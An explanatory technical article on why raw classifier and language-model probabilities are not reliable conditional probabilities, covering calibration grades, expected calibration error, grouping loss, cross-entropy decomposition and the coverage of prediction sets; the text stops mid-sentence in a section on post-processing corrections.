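# Why raw model probabilities are not reliable conditional probabilities, and what this does to prediction sets

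## What is a predicted probability supposed to mean?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they output a number between 0 and 1 for each label, with the numbers adding up to 1. A language model works the same way. Its labels are tokens (words or pieces of words), and it outputs a number for each token that could come next. People usually read these numbers as probabilities.

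Suppose a wildlife camera's classifier outputs 0.60 for coyote, 0.35 for wolf and 0.05 for dog on a blurred picture. A ranger wants a short list that contains the right animal with 90% probability. Coyote alone has only 0.60, but coyote and wolf together have 0.95, so the ranger lists those two. Whether lists made this way contain the right animal nine times in ten depends on what these numbers refer to, and the way a network produces them doesn't determine that.

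### From scores to numbers that sum to one

The last step inside the network computes one score per label, which can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ labels into raw probabilities, meaning the numbers a trained model outputs before anyone corrects them against held-out data (labelled examples kept out of training):

$$f_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

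Scores of 2.48, 1.95 and 0 give the ranger's 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The exponential makes every number positive and the division makes them sum to one. This works for any scores whatever, including those of a network with random weights that has never seen an animal. Halve the three scores and softmax returns 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14. The order of the animals is the same and the total is still one, but coyote and wolf now add up to only 0.86, so the ranger would have to keep the dog as well. The sum cannot tell anyone which version is right. (Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides the scores by a number chosen on held-out data.)

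*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes softmax outputs as an attempt to estimate the conditional probability of each label, with no guarantee that the estimates are good. The conditional probability $P(Y = y \mid X = x)$ is the true chance that the label $Y$ is $y$ given the full input $x$. For the blurred picture, the conditional probability of "coyote" is the share of coyotes among all the pictures the camera could take that match this one pixel for pixel. That share is 0 or 1 when the picture leaves no doubt, as a sharp one might, but it can fall in between for a blurred picture because the matching pictures may include both coyotes and other animals.

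Nobody can look this share up, because the same picture almost never occurs twice. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 0.7 probability of rain for tomorrow. Whether or not it rains, one day's weather cannot show whether 0.7 was the right number. Having many people label the same picture partly solves this problem. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes work that uses the annotators' votes as the target distribution for each input. But the votes measure how much annotators disagree, which may not be the chance that the animal was a coyote.

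### Three grades of calibration

A user can check predicted probabilities against outcomes over many predictions. Calibration means that the probabilities match the frequencies observed among the cases that received them. There is one natural way to define this when there are only two labels, but with more labels there are at least three, which differ in which cases they count as having received the same prediction.

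Top-label calibration uses only the highest number in each output. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, took it as their definition of perfect calibration. With $\hat{y}(X)$ for the label that has the highest raw probability, it requires

$$P\big(Y = \hat{y}(X) \mid \max_k f_k(X) = c\big) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

Out of 100 answers given at 0.80, 80 should be right. This condition pools all the labels, so their errors can cancel. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier with two possible outputs, each equally common. When it outputs (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the three labels occur with frequencies (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). When it outputs (0.4, 0.6, 0.0), they occur with frequencies (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The top number is 0.6 both times, and the answer is right 70% of the time for the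 first output and 50% for the second. The average is 60%, so the classifier meets the condition. Yet every probability it outputs is wrong, and the label given zero probability in the second output occurs in one out of five of those cases.

Something similar happens in real networks. Gupta and Ramdas examined ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. Among answers with a top probability between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence nearly matched overall accuracy, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Gupta and Ramdas therefore propose a stricter condition that also holds the predicted label fixed. They call this condition "top-label calibration" and, like many other authors, call the one in the formula above "confidence calibration".

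Per-label calibration takes each label's number on its own:

$$P\big(Y = k \mid f_k(X) = s\big) = s \quad \text{for every label } k \text{ and every } s.$$

Among all pictures with 0.35 for wolf, 35% must show wolves, whether or not wolf was the top answer. Full calibration looks at the whole list of numbers at once. Writing $f(X)$ for the list and $s = (s_1, \dots, s_K)$ for a particular value of it, the condition is

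$$P\big(Y = k \mid f(X) = s\big) = s_k \quad \text{for every label } k \text{ and every } s.$$

If ten inputs all receive (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), then one should carry the first label, two the second and seven the third. Another example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues shows how much this adds. Their classifier has six possible outputs, all equally common:

| Output | First label occurs | Second label occurs | Third label occurs |
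|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The classifier gives the first label a probability of 0.1 in two rows of the table. The label's actual frequencies in those rows are 0% and 20%, which average to 10%. The average also matches the predicted probability for every other label and number, so the classifier has per-label calibration. It also has top-label calibration, because the highest probability is always 0.6 and the top label is correct 60% of the time on average. But in no row do all three probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, the second label never occurs when the output is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), yet the classifier gives it a probability of 0.1.

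Full calibration implies both of the weaker grades, because if every complete list of probabilities is right, averaging over the lists that share one number leaves that number right. The table shows that the reverse fails. Surveys usually rank per-label calibration above top-label calibration, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) calls it the more restrictive of the two. That is a fair rule of thumb, but per-label calibration does not guarantee top-label calibration. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with 40 inputs and three labels. Every label's probabilities match its frequencies, yet only 7 of the 20 answers given at 0.4 are right, or 35%. This happens because the per-label check for 0.4 also counts inputs where another label had 0.6 and ranked first.

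Full calibration matters most for a list of several answers, but people can rarely test it. Gupta and Ramdas put the limit at four or five labels, because with more labels there are too many possible lists of probabilities and too few cases of each. Testing it directly is impossible for a language model's vocabulary.

### Calibrated, and still wrong about each input

Even a fully calibrated classifier can be far from the conditional probabilities. Suppose that half the animals passing the camera are coyotes, 30% are wolves and 20% are dogs. A program that ignores the picture and prints (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) every time is fully calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove more generally that grouping inputs by any feature and reporting the true label frequencies in each group gives a fully calibrated classifier. A constant feature gives the program that ignores the picture, and a feature that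 identifies the input completely gives the conditional probabilities themselves. Between these extremes there are usually infinitely many calibrated classifiers, which give different probabilities for the same input.

Even a classifier that is both calibrated and accurate can give probabilities that are not close to the true conditional ones. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) constructs a two-label classifier with perfect calibration and the best possible accuracy, whose probabilities differ from the conditional ones at every input. This is possible because accuracy with two labels depends only on which side of one half the probability falls. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.7 to two equally large groups of inputs, one with a true chance of 0.55 and the other with a true chance of 0.85. The score is calibrated because the true chances average 0.7, and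 accuracy is unaffected because both are above one half.

In their medical example, a calibrated model gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. Everyone in one half of the group could have it, and 20% of the other half, so 0.6 would not be the right probability for anyone. Perez-Lebel and colleagues study this discrepancy, called grouping loss. They estimate it by splitting inputs with the same score into regions and comparing how often the outcome occurs in each. If inputs scored 0.7 split into one region where the frequency is 0.6 and another where it is 0.8, the score hides a real difference. The method gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, so it can reveal a problem but cannot show that none remains. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the confidence attached to a language model's answers.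 It notes that the calibration error can be zero even when confidence differs from the actual probability, because errors above and below cancel out.

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. It sorts predictions into bins by their probability and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence (predictions higher than the observed frequency), and points above it indicate underconfidence. The idea is older than machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a 1920 table in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40 to 49% bin, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low.

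Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. For each bin, take the absolute difference between average predicted probability and the share of right answers, then average over the bins, weighting each one by how many predictions it holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{share right}_m - \text{average probability}_m\big|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ the total number of predictions. Pavlovic works through an example with nine predictions, three labels and five equal-width bins. The top probabilities are 0.78, 0.64, 0.58, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.83 for the six correct predictions, and 0.92, 0.51 and 0.63 for the three wrong ones.

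| Bin | Predictions | Average probability | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is about 0.104. The 0.6 to 0.8 bin is underconfident, and the other two occupied bins are overconfident. ECE drops the sign of each bin's error, so it does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, which is the most important thing to know when building prediction sets.

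The ECE also depends on the bins. With all nine predictions in a single bin, it is 0.049. With ten bins (a value on a boundary goes into the lower one), it is 0.176. Changing the prediction of 0.70 to 0.701 moves it into the next bin and raises the ECE to 0.235. Lane lists this kind of discontinuity among seven weaknesses of the measure. Nine predictions are far too few for a serious estimate, but large samples do not remove the problem. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can only lower a model's measured calibration error, since errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel. They tested a recalibrated network on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, and found that the error estimated with 15 bins was around 0.02, when the real one was at least twice that.

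Using more bins creates the opposite problem, because noise inflates the estimate. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the standard estimate of calibration error is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. With only one prediction per bin, a calibrated prediction of 0.7 contributes a difference of 0.3 when the answer is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, which averages 0.42. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator is guaranteed to converge to the true squared calibration error without some assumptions about the data.

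ECE is still useful despite these problems. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) varied the number of bins for a set of clinical classifiers. Total ECE changed moderately, but the main finding, a much larger error on positive cases than on negative ones, held for every number of bins tested. A large ECE on a large sample is good evidence that a model is miscalibrated, though a small ECE is much weaker evidence that it is well calibrated.

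The more serious limitation for prediction sets is that ECE, as researchers normally report it, covers only the top label. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a car's camera system that outputs 0.9 for "no creature", 0.1 for "person" and 0 for "animal", and a rival system that swaps the last two numbers. ECE treats the two outputs as identical, although the difference matters to a driver. Averaging a separate ECE over every label includes the lower probabilities, but large relative errors in them add little to the result. Lane observes that if a model gives many labels a probability of 0.001 and they occur at a rate of 0.01, the ECE is tiny even though the probabilities are too low by a factor of ten. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of the probabilities are this small.

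### Coverage, and three ways to choose a set

A prediction set is a set of labels offered in place of a single answer, like the ranger's coyote and wolf. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. Writing $C(x)$ for the set produced on input $x$ and $1-\alpha$ for the target, average coverage requires

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where the probability runs over all inputs. Coverage for a given input requires the same thing at each one separately:

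$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Average coverage and coverage given the input differ greatly in practice. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B, and sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B. Average coverage is exactly 90%, but the sets are worthless for members of B. Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021) illustrate the difference with re-arrest forecasts in *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*. An average guarantee applies to offenders taken together, whereas a guarantee given the input would have to hold among, say, 26-year-old men with five prior arrests. They also cite a proof that the stronger guarantee is generally impossible with a finite sample. Conformal prediction, which uses labelled held-out data to choose the threshold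 for a set, guarantees average coverage.

The coverage of a set at input $x$ is the sum of the true conditional probabilities of its labels. If we knew those probabilities, we could add labels until the sum was high enough. The ranger did this with raw probabilities instead. Their sum over the chosen labels, 0.95 in the example, is the predicted mass of the set. It equals the coverage at that input only if the true probabilities of those labels have the same sum.

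There are three common rules for choosing the labels:

- The cumulative set adds labels from most to least probable until the predicted mass reaches the target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, call this rule "naive", and in text generation it goes by the names top-p and nucleus sampling.
- The top-k set contains the $k$ labels with the highest raw probabilities, however large or small those are.
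- The cut-off set contains every label whose own raw probability is at least a fixed number $t$.

On the blurred picture, a cumulative set with a 90% target, a top-2 set and a cut-off set with $t = 0.10$ all consist of coyote and wolf. They differ on other inputs. If the classifier gives coyote 0.97 on a sharp picture, the cumulative and cut-off sets contain only coyote, while the top-2 set still contains two labels. If a classifier with twenty labels gives each of them 0.05, the cumulative set contains eighteen labels and the cut-off set is empty.

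### Cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Most classifiers and language models learn to produce their raw probabilities by minimizing cross-entropy, which is the average loss over many examples. The loss for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. If the blurred picture shows a coyote, the loss is $-\ln 0.60 = 0.51$ nats. The loss is 1.05 nats if it shows a wolf and 3.00 if it shows a dog. If the model gave the true label a probability of zero, the loss is infinite.

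Now suppose that the true conditional probabilities for the picture are $p = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20)$, while the model outputs $q = (0.60, 0.35, 0.05)$. The expected loss on such pictures is

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = 0.50 \times 0.51 + 0.30 \times 1.05 + 0.20 \times 3.00 \approx 1.17 \text{ nats}.$$

A model that output $p$ itself would still have an expected loss of 1.03 nats, because the picture really is ambiguous. This floor is the entropy of $p$. The excess of 0.14 nats is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one:

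$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Therefore, only the conditional distribution minimises expected cross-entropy, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. But a measured loss of 1.17 nats gives only the sum of the entropy and the divergence. Someone who does not know $p$ cannot tell whether that loss came from an ambiguous picture with good probabilities or a clearer one with bad probabilities.

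## Why does low cross-entropy not guarantee correct probabilities?

There is good reason to expect training on cross-entropy to produce correct probabilities, because the true probability minimizes the expected loss. A loss with this property is called proper. Suppose that pictures of a certain kind show a coyote 90% of the time, and treat all other animals as one label. A model that outputs 0.90 for coyote on these pictures has an expected loss of 0.325 nats. The expected loss rises to 0.346 if the model outputs 0.95 and to 0.362 if it outputs 0.80, and it is lowest at 0.90.

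Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that the predictor with the lowest expected loss among all possible predictors outputs the conditional probability at every input. Cross-entropy is also a sound way to compare two models on the same data. The entropy of the labels is the same for both, so the model with the lower expected loss has the smaller average KL divergence from the conditional probabilities.

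However, training never searches over all possible predictors. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single number $x$ as input. Half of the cases have label 0, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the two ranges overlap, from −1 to 1, the true chance of label 1 is 0.5. Outside the overlap, the label is certain. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it cannot match these probabilities exactly. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives label 1 a probability of about 0.79 at $x = 0.9$, where the true chance is 0.5. Always predicting 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher. Neural networks are far more flexible, though how close they come to calibration depends on the architecture, the data and the training method.

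### Splitting the loss into three parts

To see what can go wrong, it helps to take the loss apart. Write $p(x)$ for the conditional probabilities at input $x$ and $f(x)$ for the model's output. Recall that the expected loss at one input is the entropy of $p(x)$ plus the KL divergence from $p(x)$ to $f(x)$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln f_Y(X)] = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(X) \,\|\, f(X)\big).$$

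The first term, $H(Y \mid X)$, is the average entropy that remains once the input is known. No model can get below it. The second term is the excess, and it splits further. Let $c(x)$ be the actual label frequencies among all inputs that receive the same output as $x$. If the model is fully calibrated, $c(x)$ equals $f(x)$. Since $\frac{p_k}{f_k} = \frac{p_k}{c_k} \cdot \frac{c_k}{f_k}$, the divergence at one input is

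$$\sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{f_k} = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{c_k} + \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{c_k}{f_k}.$$

Now average over all the inputs that share one output. In the last sum, $c$ and $f$ are the same for all of these inputs and only $p$ varies. The average of $p$ over them is $c$, by definition, so the last sum becomes $\sum_k c_k \ln (c_k / f_k)$, which is the KL divergence from $c$ to $f$. The other sum becomes the average divergence of the individual $p$ from their shared mean $c$. This is the mutual information $I(Y; X \mid f(X))$: how much the full input would still reveal about the label to someone who already knew the model's output. Averaging over all outputs gives the full decomposition:

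$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\ln f_Y(X)]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid f(X)) \,\|\, f(X)\big)}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{I\big(Y; X \mid f(X)\big)}_{\text{grouping term}}.$$

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a general identity that holds for every proper loss and includes this one as a special case. According to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), Sanders separated calibration from the rest of a forecast's squared error in 1963, and Kull and Flach introduced the grouping loss in 2015.

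The following table applies the decomposition to five cases with two labels. All probabilities refer to the first label and all losses are in nats.

| True chance | Model's output | Entropy | Calibration | Grouping | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for every input | 0.80 for every input | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for half, 0.61 for half | 0.80 for every input | 0.36 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
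| 1 for 80% of inputs, 0 for 20% | 0.80 for every input | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for half, 0.61 for half | 0.99 and 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 for half, 0.61 for half | 0.99 and 0.61 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

In the second row, the model outputs 0.80 for every input, although the true probability is 0.99 for half of the inputs and 0.61 for the other half. These average to 0.80, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but every individual probability is wrong by 19 percentage points. Outputs and labels alone can't distinguish the first three rows, because in each row the output is always 0.80, the first label occurs 80% of the time and the loss is 0.50. Yet the model is exactly right in the first row, while in the third it ignores an input that completely determines the label.

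In the fourth row, the loss is almost the same but the fault is different. The model tells the two groups apart but is overconfident about one of them. Replacing every output of 0.89 with 0.61 would fix this and lower the loss to 0.36. No such replacement can help when every input receives 0.80, because any new number would still apply to both groups. Berta and colleagues prove that the calibration term equals the reduction in loss from the best possible replacement of outputs. One can therefore estimate it by fitting a recalibration function on held-out data and measuring how much the loss falls. When they did this throughout training for the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they found that the calibration term was still above zero when the validation loss was lowest.

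Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also show that the grouping term vanishes only when the output retains everything in the input that bears on the label. This condition is demanding, and trying to meet it can worsen calibration. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with decision trees, which sort inputs into groups and output the label frequencies of the training examples in each group. Under squared error, a tree with only one group had a calibration loss of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.15. A more finely divided tree reduced the grouping loss to 0.12 but had a calibration loss of 0.29, because small groups give poor estimates of frequencies. The total loss rose from 0.50 to 0.75.

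### Nobody knows the entropy of images or text

If $H(Y \mid X)$ were known, subtracting it from the measured loss would give the excess. Not knowing it hardly matters when the loss is very small, because entropy cannot be negative and so the excess cannot exceed the loss. For example, a classifier with a test loss of 0.02 nats has an excess of at most 0.02 nats. On harder tasks, where the loss is larger, this limit is too loose to be useful.

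For images, researchers have tried to estimate a related quantity, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) reports that an existing method, which uses probabilities assigned to each image's labels, gave an estimate higher than the test error of a Vision Transformer, a standard type of image classifier. Sampling error aside, that estimate must be too high, because the lowest achievable error cannot exceed an error already achieved.

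Estimates of the entropy of text disagree widely. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fitted curves to the fall in language models' losses as context grows, then extrapolated them to unlimited context. On the web-text corpus C4, four models gave limits of 0.71, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.84 bits per character. The entropy of the text does not depend on the model, so at most one of these can be right. The lowest and highest differ by about 0.45 nats for a five-character token.

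A better model narrows the range of possible excess loss, but the exact excess still depends on an uncertain floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measured a loss of 0.3337 nats per byte for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on recent text, the lowest of the models it tested, and fitted a floor of 0.3173. If that floor is right, the excess is about 0.016 nats per byte, or 0.066 for a four-byte token. If the floor is 0.30, the excess is about twice as large. The paper treats the floor as an assumption and checks how its results change with other values.

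The entropy also depends on what the input includes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that more parameters and training data shrink the excess but do not change $H(Y \mid X)$, while adding relevant context can lower it. A wildlife camera that also recorded sound would leave less doubt about the animal. The correct probabilities would also change, because they would be conditional on both the picture and the sound.

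### How much coverage error a small excess allows

Suppose that somebody did know the excess and it was small. Pinsker's inequality then limits how wrong the coverage of a prediction set can be. In the form that Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) use in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, it concerns any quantity whose absolute value is at most $B$. The averages of that quantity under two distributions differ by at most $B\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$. To apply this to a set of labels, let the quantity be $+\tfrac12$ when the label is in the set and $-\tfrac12$ when it is not. Then $B = \tfrac12$, and the difference between the two averages is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the set. So for any set $A$,

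$$|c(A) - f(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(c \,\|\, f)}.$$

Here $f(A)$ is the predicted mass of the set, and $c(A)$ is its actual coverage among inputs with the same model output. The cumulative, top-k and cut-off rules depend only on the model's output, so they choose the same set for all of these inputs. The average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so averaging over outputs shows that average coverage differs from average predicted mass by at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12 \times \text{calibration term}}$. This bound does not depend on the grouping term.

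With a calibration term of 0.02 nats, the limit is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.10$, so average coverage could be off by up to 10 percentage points. Because the limit scales with the square root of the calibration term, lowering it to 1 point would require a term a hundred times smaller, 0.0002 nats.

This limit is a worst case, and it helps to work in the other direction as well. Suppose that every input receives a set with a predicted mass of 0.95 which contains the true label only 90% of the time. The smallest calibration term that could produce this error is

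$$0.90 \ln \frac{0.90}{0.95} + 0.10 \ln \frac{0.10}{0.05} = -0.0487 + 0.0693 \approx 0.021 \text{ nats}.$$

This calculation counts only whether the label is inside or outside the set. Errors in how the model divides probability among the labels on either side can add to the divergence but never reduce it. The divergence is small because its two terms mostly cancel. The model gives labels outside the set half the probability they should have, which raises its loss in the 10% of cases where one of them occurs. Its loss is slightly lower in the other 90% because it puts too much probability inside the set.

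| Predicted mass | Actual coverage | Error | Smallest calibration term | Pinsker limit for that term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 10 points | 0.020 nats | 10 points |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 1 point | 0.001 nats | 2 points |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 points | 0.021 nats | 10 points |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 15 points | 0.140 nats | 26 points |

Pinsker's limit is nearly exact for sets with a mass around one half, but about twice as large as it needs to be for the 0.95 set with 90% coverage. That shortfall in coverage can still add as little as 0.021 nats to the loss, about a twentieth of the spread between the four extrapolated limits for C4. A language model whose 95% sets miss twice as often as they should could therefore have a loss that looks excellent.

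Averaging can also hide much larger errors on rare inputs. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a set that contains the true outcome with probability 0.30, its divergence from the true distribution on that input is at least 1.5 nats. If this happens on one input in a hundred, it can add as little as 0.015 nats to the average loss.

The same inequality applies to the coverage at individual inputs, with the divergence taken from $p(x)$ to $f(x)$, so the average error depends on the calibration and grouping terms together. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has an excess of 0.066 nats per token, its coverage at individual positions in the text could be off by up to 18 points on average. This upper bound depends on an assumed value for the lowest possible cross-entropy, and the real error may be much smaller. Braverman and colleagues also treat the excess as unknown, and they show that errors can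 grow over long generated texts.

### Measuring the grouping loss

The groups with true chances of 0.99 and 0.61 are only an example. It takes experiments to find out whether trained networks contain groups like them.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested existing image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each test image, they recorded the highest probability and whether the answer was right. They sorted the images into 15 bins by that probability and used half of the images to train a decision tree, which divided each bin into regions according to the network's internal representation of the image. They used the other half to calculate how often the network was right in each region. The grouping loss is the variance of these frequencies within a bin, minus the part due to sampling noise and bin width. It is a squared error and is not measured in nats, so the example with 0.99 and 0.61 has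 a grouping loss of $0.19^2 \approx 0.036$.

Their test images included ordinary ImageNet photographs, photographs with artificial snow, and renditions such as paintings, toys and tattoos. They also tested how well BART, a language model, judged whether a question belonged to a given topic, using topics it had seen in training and topics it had not. The last column gives the grouping loss after recalibration reduced the calibration loss to 0.000 in every case.

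| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Grouping loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary photographs | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, renditions | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ordinary photographs | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large, snow | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt Large, renditions | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
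| Inception, renditions | 27.3% | 0.200 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| BART, topics seen in training | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

On ordinary photographs, which resemble the training data, no network's estimated grouping loss was above 0.003. This is reassuring, although the estimates are only lower bounds and the test covered only the top label. On unfamiliar data, the grouping loss was often substantial. The clearest case is ConvNeXt Large on snowy pictures, because its calibration loss was only 0.002 and a reliability diagram would have shown little wrong. ConvNeXt Tiny on renditions had the same grouping loss as the example with 0.99 and 0.61. The style of the picture seems to be part of the explanation. At the same predicted probability, the networks were right more often than average on sketches and less often on tattoos and embroidery.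 The Inception network shows the opposite pattern, with severe miscalibration and little detectable grouping loss, so neither loss can be inferred from the other.

Grouping loss matters when someone has to act on the probabilities. Suppose a platform removes posts with at least a 0.70 chance of being hate speech. If a calibrated classifier gives 0.80 to every post in a group, the platform removes them all, including the half whose true chance is 0.61. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) used grouping loss to estimate how much such mistakes worsen decisions for six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets. It compared these estimates with the actual benefit of going beyond recalibration, for example by retraining the last layer. The estimates explained about half of the variation in that benefit ($r^2 \approx 0.5$). Calibration error, the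 Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) and a standard measure of ranking quality each explained at most a tenth.

Similar evidence exists for language models' answers to factual questions. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked several open models, including LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B, for people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. They measured confidence either by asking the model to state a probability or by checking how well repeated answers agreed, so neither score was a raw token probability. For LLaMA-7B's agreement scores on the composer questions, recalibration reduced the calibration loss from 0.256 to 0.002, but the estimated grouping loss rose from 0.047 to 0.088. Grouping loss can rise because recalibration can give the same new value to answers that had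 different scores. For Mistral-7B on birth years, the reliability curve over all 5,000 people was close to the diagonal. When Chen and colleagues split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

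## What makes trained classifiers over- or underconfident?

Replacing the overconfident model's outputs of 0.89 in the last section with 0.61, the true frequency, lowered its loss. Błasiok and colleagues show that a two-label predictor is miscalibrated exactly when applying some function to its outputs, as this replacement does, would lower its expected proper loss.

The proof is short. Write $f(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to label 1, and let $c(v)$ be the frequency of label 1 among the inputs with output $v$. A function $\kappa$ gives all of these inputs the same new output $\kappa(v)$, so their expected loss becomes

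$$c(v)\,\ell(1, \kappa(v)) + (1 - c(v))\,\ell(0, \kappa(v)),$$

where $\ell(y, u)$ is the loss for predicting $u$ when the label is $y$. If the loss is strictly proper, as cross-entropy is, this expression has its lowest value at $\kappa(v) = c(v)$ and nowhere else. For a calibrated predictor, $c(v) = v$, so every output is already at the lowest point and no $\kappa$ can improve on it. For a miscalibrated one, the function $\kappa(v) = c(v)$ lowers the loss wherever $c(v)$ differs from $v$ and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The argument also works for more than two labels, with $v$ standing for the whole list of probabilities and full calibration in place of the two-label kind.

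A model can meet this condition while its loss is far above the minimum, because the grouping term can still be large.

### Allowing only gradual corrections

A neural network cannot be expected to apply every possible $\kappa$, since some of these functions jump sharply between neighbouring outputs. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove a second version that allows only gradual corrections. The output $v$ becomes $v + \eta(v)$, which must stay between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning $|\eta(u) - \eta(v)| \le |u - v|$ for any two outputs $u$ and $v$. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in squared error that such a correction can achieve.

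They measure miscalibration with the smooth calibration error, which uses the same kind of function:

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))\,\eta(f(X))\big],$$

where $\eta$ is 1-Lipschitz and takes values between −1 and 1. If every output is 0.20 too high, choosing $\eta = -1$ everywhere gives an error of 0.20. But suppose that half of the inputs receive 0.70 and have a frequency of 0.80, while the other half receive 0.71 and have a frequency of 0.61. Each output is wrong by 0.10, yet the smooth calibration error is only 0.0005, because $\eta$ can differ by at most 0.01 between the two outputs. This makes sense, since moving both outputs to 0.705 would make the model perfectly calibrated.

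For squared error, the result is

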